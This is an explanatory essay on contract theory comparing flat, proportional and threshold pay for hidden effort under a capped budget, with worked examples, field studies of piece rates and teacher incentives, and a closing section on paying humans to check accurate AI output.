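# Constant, linear and threshold payments compared: motivating hidden effort on a limited budget

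## The problem: hidden effort, a noisy result and a limit on pay

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how people use agreed payments to get others to act in their interest. One of its central problems is how to motivate someone whose effort the payer cannot see. The payer sees only a measured result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and she has a limited sum to spend. The simplest rules are to pay the same amount whatever the result, to pay in proportion to the result, or to pay a fixed amount if the result reaches a threshold. All three can have the same maximum payment and still lead to very different amounts of effort.

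Economists call the payer the principal and the worker the agent, and by convention the principal is "she" and the agent "he". Hart and Holmström, in *The theory of contracts*, give the examples of workers and firms, managers and owners, doctors and patients, and lawyers and clients. Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing*, give a newer example, in which someone who pays for a fact-check can judge the finished work but cannot see whether the checker traced the claims to primary sources or made a quick guess. "Effort" can stand for hours, care or money spent on materials, and Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, warns against taking the word literally. In every case the principal benefits from the result while the agent bears the cost of the effort, and economists call the resulting conflict moral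 hazard.

### How the model works

The principal first announces a contract, a rule that assigns a payment to every possible outcome, and she cannot change it afterwards. The agent reads the contract and privately picks an action, which is one of the effort levels available to him. Chance then produces an outcome, both sides see it, and the principal pays the amount the contract assigns to it. Payments depend on the outcome because she never observes the action.

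Some notation makes this exact. Write c(a) for what action a costs the agent. Outcomes run from 0 to m, like scores on a test with m items, and f(j | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome j. If t(j) is the payment after outcome j, the agent who takes action a can expect

u(a) = Σ f(j | a) × t(j) − c(a),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. This is his average payment minus his cost, and he picks the action that makes it largest. If two actions tie, the usual assumption is that he takes the one the principal prefers, since a tiny extra payment would tip him that way.

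The basic model also assumes that both sides know all the costs and probabilities, and that the agent has some action that costs him nothing. Since he can take that action and payments are never negative, he cannot lose by accepting the contract, so the principal can assume he will sign. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that if every action costs something, she can add the cost of the least costly one to every payment. This does not change which action he chooses, because the addition is the same after every outcome, but it raises the largest payment.

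*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example of how an agent's choice responds to payments. The agent can idle at cost 0, work moderately at cost 1 or work hard at cost 2. Idling always gives a worthless outcome. Moderate work gives a middling or a good outcome with equal probability, and hard work gives a middling outcome with probability 1/6 and a good one with probability 5/6. Suppose the principal pays 1 for a middling outcome and 3 for a good one. Moderate work then earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after his cost. Hard work earns him about 2.67 on average but only 0.67 after his cost, so he works moderately.

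Suppose the principal now pays nothing for the middling outcome and still pays 3 for the good one. The agent earns 1.5 on average from moderate work and 2.5 from hard work. After subtracting the cost of his effort, he is left with 0.5 either way, and he breaks the tie in favor of hard work. He works harder even though she has cut one payment and raised none. The difference in average pay between actions motivates him, and paying for the middling outcome had narrowed that difference.

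To implement an action is to set payments under which that action is the agent's best choice. For action a this requires, against every alternative b,

Σ [f(j | a) − f(j | b)] × t(j) ≥ c(a) − c(b).

The left side is the extra pay the agent can expect from a, and the right side is the extra cost. If he can reproduce exactly the same odds of every outcome by mixing other actions at a lower average cost, no payments based on outcomes will make him choose a, however much money the principal has.

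The modern form of the model goes back to Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, and Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*. Holmström followed the economist James Mirrlees in treating an action as a choice among probability distributions over outcomes, written f(j | a) above. Many economists of the time used calculus to find the agent's best choice, looking for a point where a small change in effort would leave him no better or worse off. Mirrlees showed that this shortcut is not always valid, and Grossman and Hart offered a procedure that avoids it. In the version that Dütting and colleagues present, one finds the cheapest payments that implement each action, then decides which action is worth implementing.

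A more recent paper, *Delegated Classification* by Saig and colleagues, compares the three simple rules with the same maximum payment for each. The principal hires a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, for instance to help a hospital decide which patients to admit. The provider's hidden action is the number of training examples he pays for, and the outcome is the number of test cases the classifier gets right. In the paper's illustration, the threshold rule gave the principal the highest expected accuracy.

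### Why a poor result does not prove idleness

Suppose the hospital receives a classifier that gets 74 per cent of the test cases right. The provider may have paid for plenty of data but drawn an unhelpful sample, or he may have skimped. As Saig and colleagues point out, the principal (here, the hospital) can never know for certain which happened. Luck also affects the test score, because a good classifier can do badly on a short test.

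Sometimes an outcome does prove that the agent slacked. Holmström's 1979 paper describes a case in which the outcome is the agent's effort plus a random number between 0 and 1. An agent who supplies an effort of 5 can then never produce less than 5, so an outcome of 4.8 proves that he supplied less. A severe enough penalty for outcomes below 5 secures the effort, and an agent who supplies it is never penalised. Holmström excluded such cases by assuming that the range of possible outcomes is the same whatever the agent does. Effort then changes only how probable each outcome is, so no outcome can prove that the agent slacked.

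Hart and Holmström explain that the principal can work out the agent's action before she sees the outcome, so she doesn't need the outcome to infer it. She knows his costs and his odds, and can calculate which action her contract makes best for him. If the contract makes hard work his best choice, she knows that a poor result is bad luck. She still has to pay less for it, because an agent who could count on full pay after a poor result would have no reason to work hard.

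### A floor and a ceiling on payments

Limited liability means that the agent never has to pay the principal, so t(j) is zero or more after every outcome. Without this limit, the problem would have an easy solution for an agent who cares only about averages. The principal could in effect rent him the job, as Holmström describes in the 2016 lecture. The agent would pay her a fixed fee and keep everything the work brings in. He would then receive all the gains from extra effort, so he would work as hard as is worthwhile. But after a run of bad luck he would owe more than he had earned, which limited liability rules out. The principal therefore has to rely on rewards instead of fines, and she may pay the agent more than he would have needed to accept the job.

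In much of the older literature, including the 1979 paper, the difficulty comes from the agent's dislike of risk. He values pay that varies with luck at less than its average, so the principal has to make up the difference. In *Delegated Classification*, the agent is indifferent to risk, and the difficulty comes from having both a floor and a ceiling on payments.

The ceiling on pay is the budget, B. Holmström had already used an upper limit in 1979, when he kept payments between a lower bound that reflects the agent's wealth and an upper bound that reflects the principal's. He did this partly for a technical reason, since a best contract may not exist without bounds. But a principal can also simply have a fixed sum to spend, and it is then important to specify what that sum limits.

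A budget can limit the largest payment or the average payment. If an agent earns a bonus of 100 one time in ten, the average payment is 10, but the principal needs a budget of 100 to be able to pay him if he succeeds. Feldman and colleagues use the stricter limit, under which total payments must stay within the budget whatever the outcomes. The principal must therefore reserve money for bonuses that the workers may never earn. A researcher with one grant and one contractor faces this strict limit. A large firm that runs thousands of similar contracts is closer to caring about the average, since good and bad outcomes roughly cancel out.

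The cheapest contract for a given action depends on the kind of limit. A min-budget contract implements the action with the smallest maximum payment, and a min-pay contract implements it with the smallest average payment. Saig and colleagues show that, with no limit on payments, the same actions are implementable in both problems, but the two contracts can look quite different. From here on, "budget" means the cap on the largest payment, which is the main case.

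### What the principal is trying to achieve

One aim is to get the most effort that a given budget can buy. In *Delegated Classification*, for example, the principal wants the most accurate classifier she can get from payments between 0 and B, and she places no value on money left over. This assumption suits anyone whose funds are earmarked, though it may seem odd for a business. *Multi-agent contract design with a budget* (2024) states explicitly that the principal can use the budget only for rewards and places no value on any unspent part.

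The more common aim in contract theory is profit, the average value of the outcome to the principal minus the average payment. The example with idle, moderate and hard work shows that the two aims can lead to different choices. In the original version, a middling outcome is worth 1 to the principal and a good one 7. Hard work is then worth 6 on average and she pays 2.5 for it, which gives her the highest profit she can reach, 3.5. If a good outcome is worth only 3, hard work still costs her at least 2.5 on average but is worth only about 2.67, so her profit is at most 0.17. She would do better to pay 1 for either a middling or a good outcome, which gets her moderate work worth 2 and a profit of 1. A principal with an earmarked budget of 3 would buy hard work in both versions.

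A principal can also have both concerns at once. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) studies teams under a budget and considers profit, the chance of success, and social welfare, which is the value of the project minus the cost of the effort. It proves that, under certain conditions on how the members' efforts combine, a method that comes within a constant factor of the best result on one of these aims can be turned into a method that does so on the others. This is reassuring for someone choosing a team, but it doesn't help in choosing between a proportional payment and a bar, because the projects either succeed or fail, so the only choice about each member's pay is how much he gets for success.

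### The three contracts

The table gives the formulas for the three rules when outcomes range from 0 to m and the budget is B. The last two columns show what the agent would receive for 6 and for 9 correct items out of ten, using an example threshold of 7.

| Contract | Payment after outcome j | 6 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | t(j) = B | B | B |
| Linear | t(j) = B × j/m | 0.6B | 0.9B |
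| Threshold | t(j) = B if j ≥ j₀, otherwise 0 | 0 | B |

The budget fixes the slope of the linear contract, because a perfect score can pay no more than B and so each correct item can add at most B/m. Economists often write linear contracts as a base wage plus a share of the result, but when the largest payment is capped, a base wage leaves less money for the slope. Under the threshold contract, the principal chooses only the bar j₀. This contract belongs to a wider family of all-or-nothing contracts, under which she pays either B or nothing but may reward any set of outcomes, including sets with gaps.

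Holmström argues in his Nobel lecture that an analyst who assumes a linear scheme or a bonus from the outset cannot explain why different situations call for different incentives, and may miss the most important trade-offs. This is a reasonable objection to starting from a short list of forms like this one. Saig and colleagues avoid the problem by searching over every contract that stays within the budget and then asking when the best one takes a simple form. The constant and linear contracts are still worth comparing because they are familiar ways to pay people and their shortcomings are instructive.

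### An example with ten test items

One example is enough to compare all three payment schemes. An agent does a piece of work, and the principal checks it on ten test items. Careless work costs the agent 0 and gets each item right with probability 0.5. Careful work costs him 1 and gets each item right with probability 0.8. Results on the items are independent, and the outcome is the number right. The example is a shortened version of one by Saig and colleagues, who use fifteen items with the same costs and success rates.

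If p is the chance of getting one item right, the probability of getting exactly j out of ten right is C(10, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ, where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from ten. That gives the following distributions.

| Items right | Careless work (cost 0) | Careful work (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 4.4% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 11.7% | 0.1% |
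| 4 | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 24.6% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 20.5% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 11.7% | 20.1% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% |

A careless agent gets 5 items right on average and a careful agent gets 8, but the two distributions overlap a good deal in the middle. A careful agent scores exactly 6 about one time in eleven, and a careless agent about one time in five. Even a score of zero does not prove carelessness, because a careful agent gets one about once in ten million attempts, compared with about once in a thousand for a careless agent.

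One unit of money equals the agent's cost of working carefully, so a budget of 2 is twice that cost. If the principal could watch him work, she would need a budget of only 1, which she would pay only if he worked carefully. But she sees only the score, so whether a budget is enough depends on the contract she writes.

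## Constant payment: why it buys only the cheapest effort

A flat fee gives a provider hired to train a classifier no reason to spend more on data than he must, even if the client offers her whole budget. Offering it all may appeal to her because, as Saig and colleagues explain, spending the whole budget on data would give her the best result if she trained the classifier herself. But when she hires a provider, he decides how much of the money to spend on data.

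### Why the size of the payment cancels

Suppose the principal pays T whatever the outcome. Under any action the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1, so the agent's average payment is

Σ f(j | a) × T = T

for every action a, and he is left with T − c(a). To choose between actions a and b, he compares

[T − c(a)] − [T − c(b)] = c(b) − c(a).

The payment is the same whichever action he takes, so only the costs affect his choice and he takes the cheapest action. In the example with ten test items, careless work costs him nothing and careful work costs 1. Carelessness therefore leaves him better off by 1 whether T is 1 (he keeps 1 rather than 0) or 100 (he keeps 100 rather than 99).

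A better test would not help either. With ten thousand items instead of ten, the score would reveal carelessness almost perfectly, but the agent would still be careless because his pay does not depend on the score. A constant contract can influence only his choice between actions that take equally little effort. He is indifferent between them and, by the usual assumption, takes the one the principal prefers.

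For the same reason, the guaranteed part of any other contract uses up budget without affecting the agent's choice. Suppose the principal has a budget of 2 and pays all of it only if the agent gets seven or more items correct. A careful agent reaches seven about 88 per cent of the time and a careless one about 17 per cent, so care raises his average pay by about 1.41, which is more than his cost of taking care. If she instead guarantees him 1 and pays the other 1 as a bonus for reaching seven, care raises his average pay by only 0.71. That is less than his cost, so he will be careless, even though the most she can pay is still 2.

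### Accepting the job is a separate decision

The level of pay does affect whether the agent takes the job. This doesn't show up in the basic model because he has a costless action and no better offer. Suppose another client offers him work that would leave him with 5 after his costs. He will turn down a flat fee of 1 and accept a flat fee of 6, but he will still work carelessly for the 6. A contract has to meet two requirements. The agent must prefer it to his alternatives, which economists call the participation constraint, and the intended action must be his best choice under it, which they call incentive compatibility. A higher flat fee helps only with participation.

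Any comparison of flat pay with performance pay has to separate how hard people work from which people do the work, because the two are easy to confuse. An employer who raises salaries may attract abler applicants and lose fewer staff, and output may then rise even though nobody is working harder. Flat pay can also drive good workers away. *Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) describes a model in which a firm that does not measure individual output pays everyone for average output, so its most productive workers can earn more at a firm that does.

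### What can keep an agent on flat pay working

The cancellation argument assumes that the principal cannot tie pay to effort itself. If she can watch the agent and pay only for careful work, his pay depends on his action even though it is the same after a good or a bad test score, so it no longer cancels when he compares actions.

The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about money and the cost of effort. Hoffman and Stanton (2025), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, a review of research on pay and management, set out a model by DellaVigna and Pope that relaxes this. A worker chooses effort e to maximise

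(s + p) × e − c(e),

where p is the payment per unit of output and s is his own inclination to work, perhaps from a sense of duty or gratitude. On flat pay p is zero, but he still works up to the point where a little more effort would cost him more than s. The size of the flat payment is still missing from the formula. It can affect effort only if the worker responds to generosity, so that a larger payment raises s. Economists call this gift exchange.

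DellaVigna and Pope tested the idea on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, by paying people to press keys repeatedly. Even small payments per unit of output raised effort more than an unconditional bonus or appeals to the task's importance did. They found no sign that small payments displaced people's own motivation. But few people enjoy pressing keys, as Hoffman and Stanton note, so there may have been little motivation to displace. The result is therefore weaker evidence about teaching or nursing.

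A third assumption is that nothing follows the payment. A freelancer on a flat fee may work carefully because he hopes the client will hire him again. Salaries within a firm can work similarly. Lazear and Shaw cite Jeffrey Immelt, who earned $1 million in base pay as a vice president of General Electric and $2.75 million in his first year as chief executive. The higher salary gives the vice presidents a reason to compete for the top job, so their pay over a career depends on results even if each salary is flat while they hold the post.

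The threat of dismissal also makes future pay depend on present conduct. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, analysed a firm that pays a flat wage and fires anyone it catches shirking. Let e be the cost of effort, q the rate at which the firm catches shirkers, and V_E and V_U the lifetime value to a worker of having a job and of being unemployed. He works only if

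q × (V_E − V_U) ≥ e.

The left side is the expected loss from shirking and the right side is the effort it saves. If a worker could find an equally good job at once, V_E and V_U would be equal and everyone would shirk. Shapiro and Stiglitz then work out the lowest wage that prevents shirking:

w = w̄ + e + e × (a + b + r) / q.

Here w̄ is unemployment benefit, a is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, b is the rate at which workers lose their jobs for reasons other than shirking, and r is the interest rate, which measures how heavily workers discount the future. Suppose effort costs the worker 1 a year, there is no unemployment benefit, and the firm catches a shirker after a year on average. If a is 2, b is 0.2 and r is 0.05, the wage must be at least 3.25. If the firm catches shirkers twice as fast, 2.125 is enough. If instead unemployed people find jobs twice as fast, the wage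 must be at least 5.25.

Economists call a wage raised for such reasons an efficiency wage. The level of pay now affects effort because a worker who is fired loses that pay. In effect this is a threshold contract, since the worker keeps a valuable job only by staying above the threshold. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the firm detects shirking directly and cannot infer it from output. Many employers, however, dismiss people for poor results, and then the threshold is the lowest result they will tolerate. The reward comes from future wages, so a principal with one task and one fixed budget cannot offer it.

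### What happened when firms stopped paying flat wages

In the 1990s Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields, moved its installers from hourly wages to a payment for each windshield. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan) reports that the chief executive, John Barlow, had calculated that installers were fitting two and a half windshields in an eight-hour day, though each took about an hour, excluding travel. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) studied the change using records on about 3,000 workers and found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent and that profits also rose.

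Part of that increase came from a change in who worked there, because payment per windshield attracts fast installers and gives them a reason to stay. Lazear attributed about half of the gain to greater effort and the rest mainly to the firm's ability to hire more productive people. Hoffman and Stanton describe the gain as "largely driven by sorting", which gives effort a smaller role. Evidence of this kind is also hard to interpret because firms choose their own pay systems, and those that expect to gain most from a change are the most likely to make it.

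Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, dealt with both difficulties in an experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that normally paid piece rates, a fixed sum for each tree. Shearer randomly selected nine of the firm's male planters and observed each of them under both systems, so the comparison did not depend on who chose to work there. The firm paid a piece rate on one part of each of three blocks of land and a fixed daily wage on the other. The ground was similar throughout each block, and each man started on a randomly chosen part. The planters did not know they were in an experiment. The firm told them it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

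Over 120 planter-days, split equally between the two systems, the men averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. After adjusting for differences between blocks of land, Shearer estimated the gain at about 20 per cent. That is close to the 22 per cent that Lazear's split implies for effort at Safelite, which makes it more plausible that effort and sorting each explain about half of Safelite's gain than that sorting explains nearly all of it. All nine men planted more on piece rates, by between 15 and 407 trees a day. The gain also varied by block, from 8 to 31 per cent.

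On fixed wages the planters still produced 83 per cent of their piece-rate output. They worked under a supervisor and presumably wanted to keep their jobs, and the simple model leaves out both of these reasons for effort. The least effort a worker can get away with in a supervised job may be quite high.

Nine men from a firm that usually pays by the tree are also a narrow sample, since people who dislike piece rates probably work elsewhere. And the gain may shrink as people tire. *Fixed Wages, Piece Rates, and Intertemporal Productivity*, another study of tree planters in British Columbia, found that output fell by 3 to 5 per cent over consecutive working days among planters on piece rates, but not among those on fixed wages. The piece-rate planters still produced more on average.

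The cost saving from piece rates was less clear than the gain in output. Each tree cost the firm about 18.6 cents under piece rates and 21.4 cents under fixed wages, a difference of 13 per cent. But planters who work less hard should accept a lower wage, so Shearer also estimated the efficiency wage that would sustain the lower effort permanently. At that wage, fixed pay would cost only 2.7 per cent more per tree than piece rates.

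Later experiments have extended the comparison to less routine work. In one by Brown and Andrabi (2023), reviewed by Hoffman and Stanton, some schools in a private chain in Pakistan gave teachers a flat 5 per cent raise, while others gave a raise that depended on performance. The experiment measured value-added, the part of the change in pupils' test scores that researchers attribute to the teacher. Performance pay raised value-added by 0.09 standard deviations of pupils' scores among teachers who had said they wanted it, but by only 0.01 among those who had preferred a flat raise. An average effect like Shearer's can therefore include people who hardly respond at all.

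The balance between effort and sorting also varies by place. In Rwanda, Leaver and colleagues (2021) found that greater effort mattered more than the selection of abler teachers. In Wisconsin, Biasi (2021) found that sorting explained about two thirds of the relative gains in districts that adopted flexible pay. Most trials of teacher incentives in the United States have produced much smaller gains than those in poorer countries. One explanation, from Hoffman and Stanton, is that American schools already monitor teachers more closely and have firm norms about matters such as attendance. If so, teachers there were already putting in, for flat pay, much of the effort that requires a bonus elsewhere.

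### When flat pay is the better choice

Sometimes the principal wants the cheapest action. In the ten-item example, careful work yields three more correct items on average and costs the agent 1. If each correct item is worth 0.3 to a principal who cares about profit, the extra care is worth only 0.9 to her, so she should not pay for it. Constant payment can also suit an agent who dislikes risk, if a steady income is worth more to him than the extra effort is worth to the principal.

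Lazear and Shaw argue that firms are more likely to pay salaries where output is expensive to measure. In the survey they cite, bonuses made up less than 2 per cent of a typical nurse's pay and more than 40 per cent of a salesperson's. A bank that paid its loan officers for each loan could find years later that many of the borrowers had defaulted.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that a fixed wage can be best even when output is easy to measure and agents respond strongly to incentives. Most jobs involve several tasks, and paying for one draws attention from the others. Suppose a teacher is content to work eight hours a day and does not mind how he divides them. On a flat salary he will split the time as the school asks, say four hours preparing pupils for tests and four encouraging their curiosity. If the school starts to pay him for test scores,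 every hour he spends on curiosity costs him money, so he moves all eight to test preparation. He may add a ninth hour, but he no longer spends any time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom note that opponents of pay based on educational testing had made the same argument.

This case for flat pay assumes the teacher would work eight hours without a bonus. If he would do nothing on a flat salary, a bonus would have no useful work to displace. The argument is strongest where people have some motivation of their own and the unmeasured part of the job matters a lot. It is weaker for tree planting, where Shearer's firm checked the quality of the work and found no difference between the two systems.

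Freeman and Kleiner (2005), as summarised by Lazear and Shaw, studied a switch from piece rates to time-based pay. Productivity fell, as expected from the cancellation argument, but profits rose because piece rates had worked against other goals, such as keeping inventories low.

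## Linear payment: how much effort a share of the result buys

An agent paid a share of the result earns more when the result is better, which gives him a reason to make an effort that he would not have under flat pay. Sharecroppers, sales agents and lawyers on contingency fees are all paid this way. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2007), in *On the Performance of Linear Contracts*, note that linear contracts are common, though seldom the best available. When the principal's budget is capped, their main weakness is that much of the money does nothing to encourage effort.

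### The incentive a linear contract gives

Write E(a) for the average outcome under action a. A linear contract pays B × j/m for outcome j, so the agent's average payment is B × E(a)/m. If he takes action a instead of a cheaper action b, his average pay rises by

B × [E(a) − E(b)] / m.

He prefers a if this is at least the extra cost, c(a) − c(b). The smallest budget that makes him prefer it is therefore

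B = m × [c(a) − c(b)] / [E(a) − E(b)].

In the example with ten test items, a careful agent gets 8 right on average and a careless one gets 5. If the principal pays B/10 per correct item from a budget of B, care raises the agent's average pay by 0.3B. Care costs him 1 in effort, so the budget must be at least 3.33. With a budget of 2, care would earn him an extra 0.6, which is less than 1, so he would be careless. A threshold contract that pays the full budget for seven or more correct items needs a budget of about 1.41.

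Lengthening the test does not strengthen the incentive under a linear contract. With a hundred items, a careful agent gets 80 right and a careless one 50, but each correct item now pays only B/100, so the difference in pay is still 0.3B, as it is with a thousand items. A longer test leaves less to luck and makes carelessness much easier to detect, but this does not change the incentive because the agent's average pay depends only on the average outcome. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, prove more generally that if the actions in two settings have the same costs and the same average outcomes, a given linear share leads to the same choice in both, even if the probabilities of particular outcomes differ.

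### Where the money goes

With a budget of 3.33, a careful agent receives 2.67 on average and a careless one 1.67. The careless agent thus collects half the budget for work that took no effort. Being careful earns an agent another 30 per cent. The principal must hold the remaining 20 per cent in reserve for perfect scores, but on average she does not spend it.

She can get careful work for less if she stops paying for scores that a careless agent reaches easily. She can also pay the full amount for a good score instead of only for a perfect one. The table shows the smallest budget that secures careful work as the range of scores over which pay rises gets narrower.

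| Payment rule | Budget needed |
|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 items right to 10 | 3.33 |
| Nothing up to 5, then rises evenly to 10 | 2.09 |
| Nothing up to 5, then rises evenly to 8 and stays there | 1.56 |
| Nothing up to 6, full payment from 7 | 1.41 |

The first rule is the linear contract and the last is the threshold contract. Most of the saving comes from the first change, which ends payment for the first five items.

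If the outcome has no upper limit, a purely linear contract cannot respect a cap. A salesperson on a fixed percentage could, in principle, sell enough to earn more than B. The principal has to stop the payment from rising once it reaches B, after which extra sales earn the salesperson nothing. A milder form of this problem arises when the best outcome is possible but very rare. If sales could reach 100 but hardly ever pass 20, a linear contract pays B/100 per sale, and the agent will hardly ever earn more than a fifth of the budget. The principal would do better to pay B/20 per sale for the first 20 sales only.

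Flat stretches of this kind are a general feature of limited pay. *Moral hazard with bounded payments* studies a principal who wants to induce a given effort at the lowest cost, but whose preferred contract would break the limits on pay. It finds that she will pay exactly the limit over some range of outcomes.

### How the agent's choice changes as his share rises

Economists usually describe a linear contract by the share α of the outcome's value that goes to the agent. If an action yields R on average and costs the agent c, he is left with αR − c on average. Plotted against α, this is a straight line that starts at −c and has slope R. At each share, the agent takes the action whose line is highest, so his choices follow the top edge of the lines, called the upper envelope.

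The example with idle, moderate and hard work shows how this goes. A middling outcome is worth 1 and a good one 7, so moderate work yields 4 on average at a cost of 1, and hard work yields 6 at a cost of 2. The agent compares 0 from idling, 4α − 1 from moderate work and 6α − 2 from hard work. He idles if his share is below a quarter, works moderately if it is between a quarter and a half, and works hard from a half upwards. For any two neighbouring actions on the envelope, he switches at the share

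α = (difference in cost) / (difference in average value).

The envelope gets steeper from left to right, so a larger share never makes him choose an action with a lower average value.

The principal keeps (1 − α)R. Between two switching points, a larger share costs her money without changing the agent's effort, so to maximize profit she needs to compare only the switching points. She keeps three quarters of 4 at a share of a quarter and half of 6 at a share of a half, which is 3 either way. Dütting and colleagues compare this with the 3.5 she can earn by paying 3 for a good outcome and nothing for a middling one. To get hard work with a linear contract, she has to pay 0.5 for a middling outcome and 3.5 for a good one, which averages 3 instead of 2.5.

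The linear contract also does worse than the bonus here when payments are capped. If the principal can pay at most 3, the agent's share of a good outcome is at most three sevenths, and he works moderately. He works hard for the bonus of 3, which is within the same cap.

Some actions are never the agent's best choice under a linear contract, whatever his share. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example with three actions that lead with certainty to results worth 1, 3 and 6, at costs to the agent of 0, 1 and 2. At a share of 0.4, which pays him 2.4 for the best result, he switches from the first action directly to the third. No share makes him choose the second, but a payment of 1 for the middle result alone would. If the budget is at least 1 but less than 2.4, a linear contract therefore gets no effort from him, although other contracts could.

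### How much profit the principal can lose

The loss from using a linear contract can be much larger than 0.5 out of 3.5. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* measures how large by comparing the profit from the best contract of any kind with the profit from the best linear one. If the agent has n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much. If the highest average value of an action is H times the lowest, the ratio of the two profits can also grow only in proportion to the logarithm of H, and the same holds for the spread of costs. If none of these quantities has a limit, the ratio can be arbitrarily large, even with only three outcomes. A very large loss therefore requires many actions, a huge spread of values and a huge spread of costs together.

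A small version of the paper's construction shows how such a loss arises. Suppose three actions lead with certainty to results worth 1, 10 and 100, at costs of 0, 8.1 and 97.2. The agent switches to the second action at a share of 0.9 and to the third at 0.99. The principal's profit is 1 if she offers no share, a tenth of 10 if she offers 0.9, and a hundredth of 100 if she offers 0.99, so she can't earn more than 1 by offering a share. But if she pays 97.2 for a result of 100 and nothing for any other result, she earns 2.8. With more actions and bigger jumps between them, the ratio of the best profit to the best profit from a linear payment gets as close as one likes to the number of actions.

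The proof that it cannot go higher uses the envelope. At a switching point the agent is indifferent between two actions, so when he moves to the better one, the principal receives the whole increase in total value (the value of the result minus the cost of the effort). That increase is at most her profit at that point. The total value of the best action is the sum of these increases, so it is at most the sum of her profits at the n switching points, and therefore at most n times the largest of them. No contract can earn her more than this total value, because the agent has to recover his costs.

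These results concern profit, and they are a poor guide to how much effort a capped budget will buy. In the example with results of 1, 10 and 100, the linear contract loses almost two thirds of the possible profit, but it can secure the most expensive action with a largest payment of 99, against 97.2 for the best contract. That difference would hardly matter to a principal with a cap. In the ten-item test, the linear contract needs more than twice the budget of the threshold contract but loses little profit. If the principal has no cap and each correct item is worth 10 to her, careful work is worth 80. She pays 2.67 for it under the linear contract, which leaves her 77.3. No contract that secures careful work could leave her more than 79, because the agent's cost is 1, so she loses about 2 per cent of the possible profit.

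How well linear contracts perform on the same kind of job can also depend on the principal's aim. Saig and colleagues find them suboptimal for hiring someone to train a classifier, because their principal has a capped budget and doesn't value unspent money. They mention a study of a similar job by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which finds linear contracts close to optimal when the principal does value the money she keeps.

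In models with an agent who dislikes risk, linear pay can also come close to the greatest possible profit. Across a range of such models, Bose and colleagues find that the best linear contract earns the principal at least 90 per cent of what the best contract of any kind would, as long as effort is reasonably productive. Their "linear" contract may pay nothing below some minimum output, like the second rule in the table above. In their main example it pays nothing for output below 4.09 and 87.9 per cent of everything above that. The principal earns 3.73, compared with 3.77 under the best contract. The two contracts pay very different amounts for very high outputs, but this hardly affects profit because output exceeds 12 less than 1.5 per cent of the time. However, neither contract has a cap, so rare outputs still matter to a principal who must keep enough money in reserve for the largest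 possible payment.

### A linear share and a threshold with the same largest payment

In *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, Keppo and Li (2025) give an example in which the two kinds of pay happen to have the same maximum. An investment firm asks a junior analyst whether to put money into a risky company or leave it somewhere safe, where it returns 1. The company is equally likely to be good or bad. A good company returns 2 with probability 3/5, and 1 and 0 with probability 1/5 each. For a bad company, the probabilities of 2 and 0 are swapped. The analyst can research the company until his verdict is right with probability γ, at a cost of (γ − 0.5)²/15.

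The best linear contract gives him a twelfth of whatever the firm's money returns. He then researches until he is right 75 per cent of the time, and the firm is left with 1.008 after paying him. The threshold contract pays him 1/6 if he recommended investing and the company returned 2, or if he advised against it and the company returned 0. He then researches until he is certain, and the firm is left with 1.1, about 9 per cent more. Neither contract pays more than 1/6, so the example also compares effort under a cap on payment.

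The 9 per cent arguably understates the difference. The firm would get 1 without an analyst by leaving its money in the safe place, so his research adds 0.008 to its profit under the linear contract and 0.1 under the threshold contract. But the comparison is not quite fair to linear pay, which depends on the analyst's recommendation only through what the firm earns. The threshold contract also rewards him for advising against a bad company, so some of its gain comes from using more information. Keppo and Li prove that in their model the best contract never leaves the firm with more than twice what the best linear contract does.

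### When effort hardly changes the average result

The incentive from a linear contract depends on how much effort changes the average outcome, so the contract becomes very expensive when that change is small. This happens when a firm pays people to check the work of an accurate AI system. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. As the AI makes fewer mistakes, it costs more to keep people looking for them. A firm may then reasonably choose a less reliable system, or stop checking and accept occasional failures.

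Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put the problem in a general form. The AI is wrong with probability p. A worker who makes an effort e catches a mistake with probability q(e), and otherwise passes it on. The final answer is correct with probability

1 − p + p × q(e).

If the worker earns R for each correct answer, checking raises his average pay by R × p × q(e), because it makes a difference only when the AI is wrong. Keeping him at a given level of effort therefore requires R to grow in proportion to 1/p.

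Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with q(e) = e and an effort cost of e²/2, so the worker chooses e = Rp. Suppose the principal wants him to catch 80 per cent of mistakes, which costs him 0.32 per answer. She must pay 8 for each correct answer if the AI is wrong one time in ten, and 80 if it is wrong one time in a hundred. In the second case, a worker who approves everything without looking earns 79.2 per answer on average, while one who checks properly earns 79.84. The careless worker therefore collects 99 per cent of the budget, compared with half in the earlier example.

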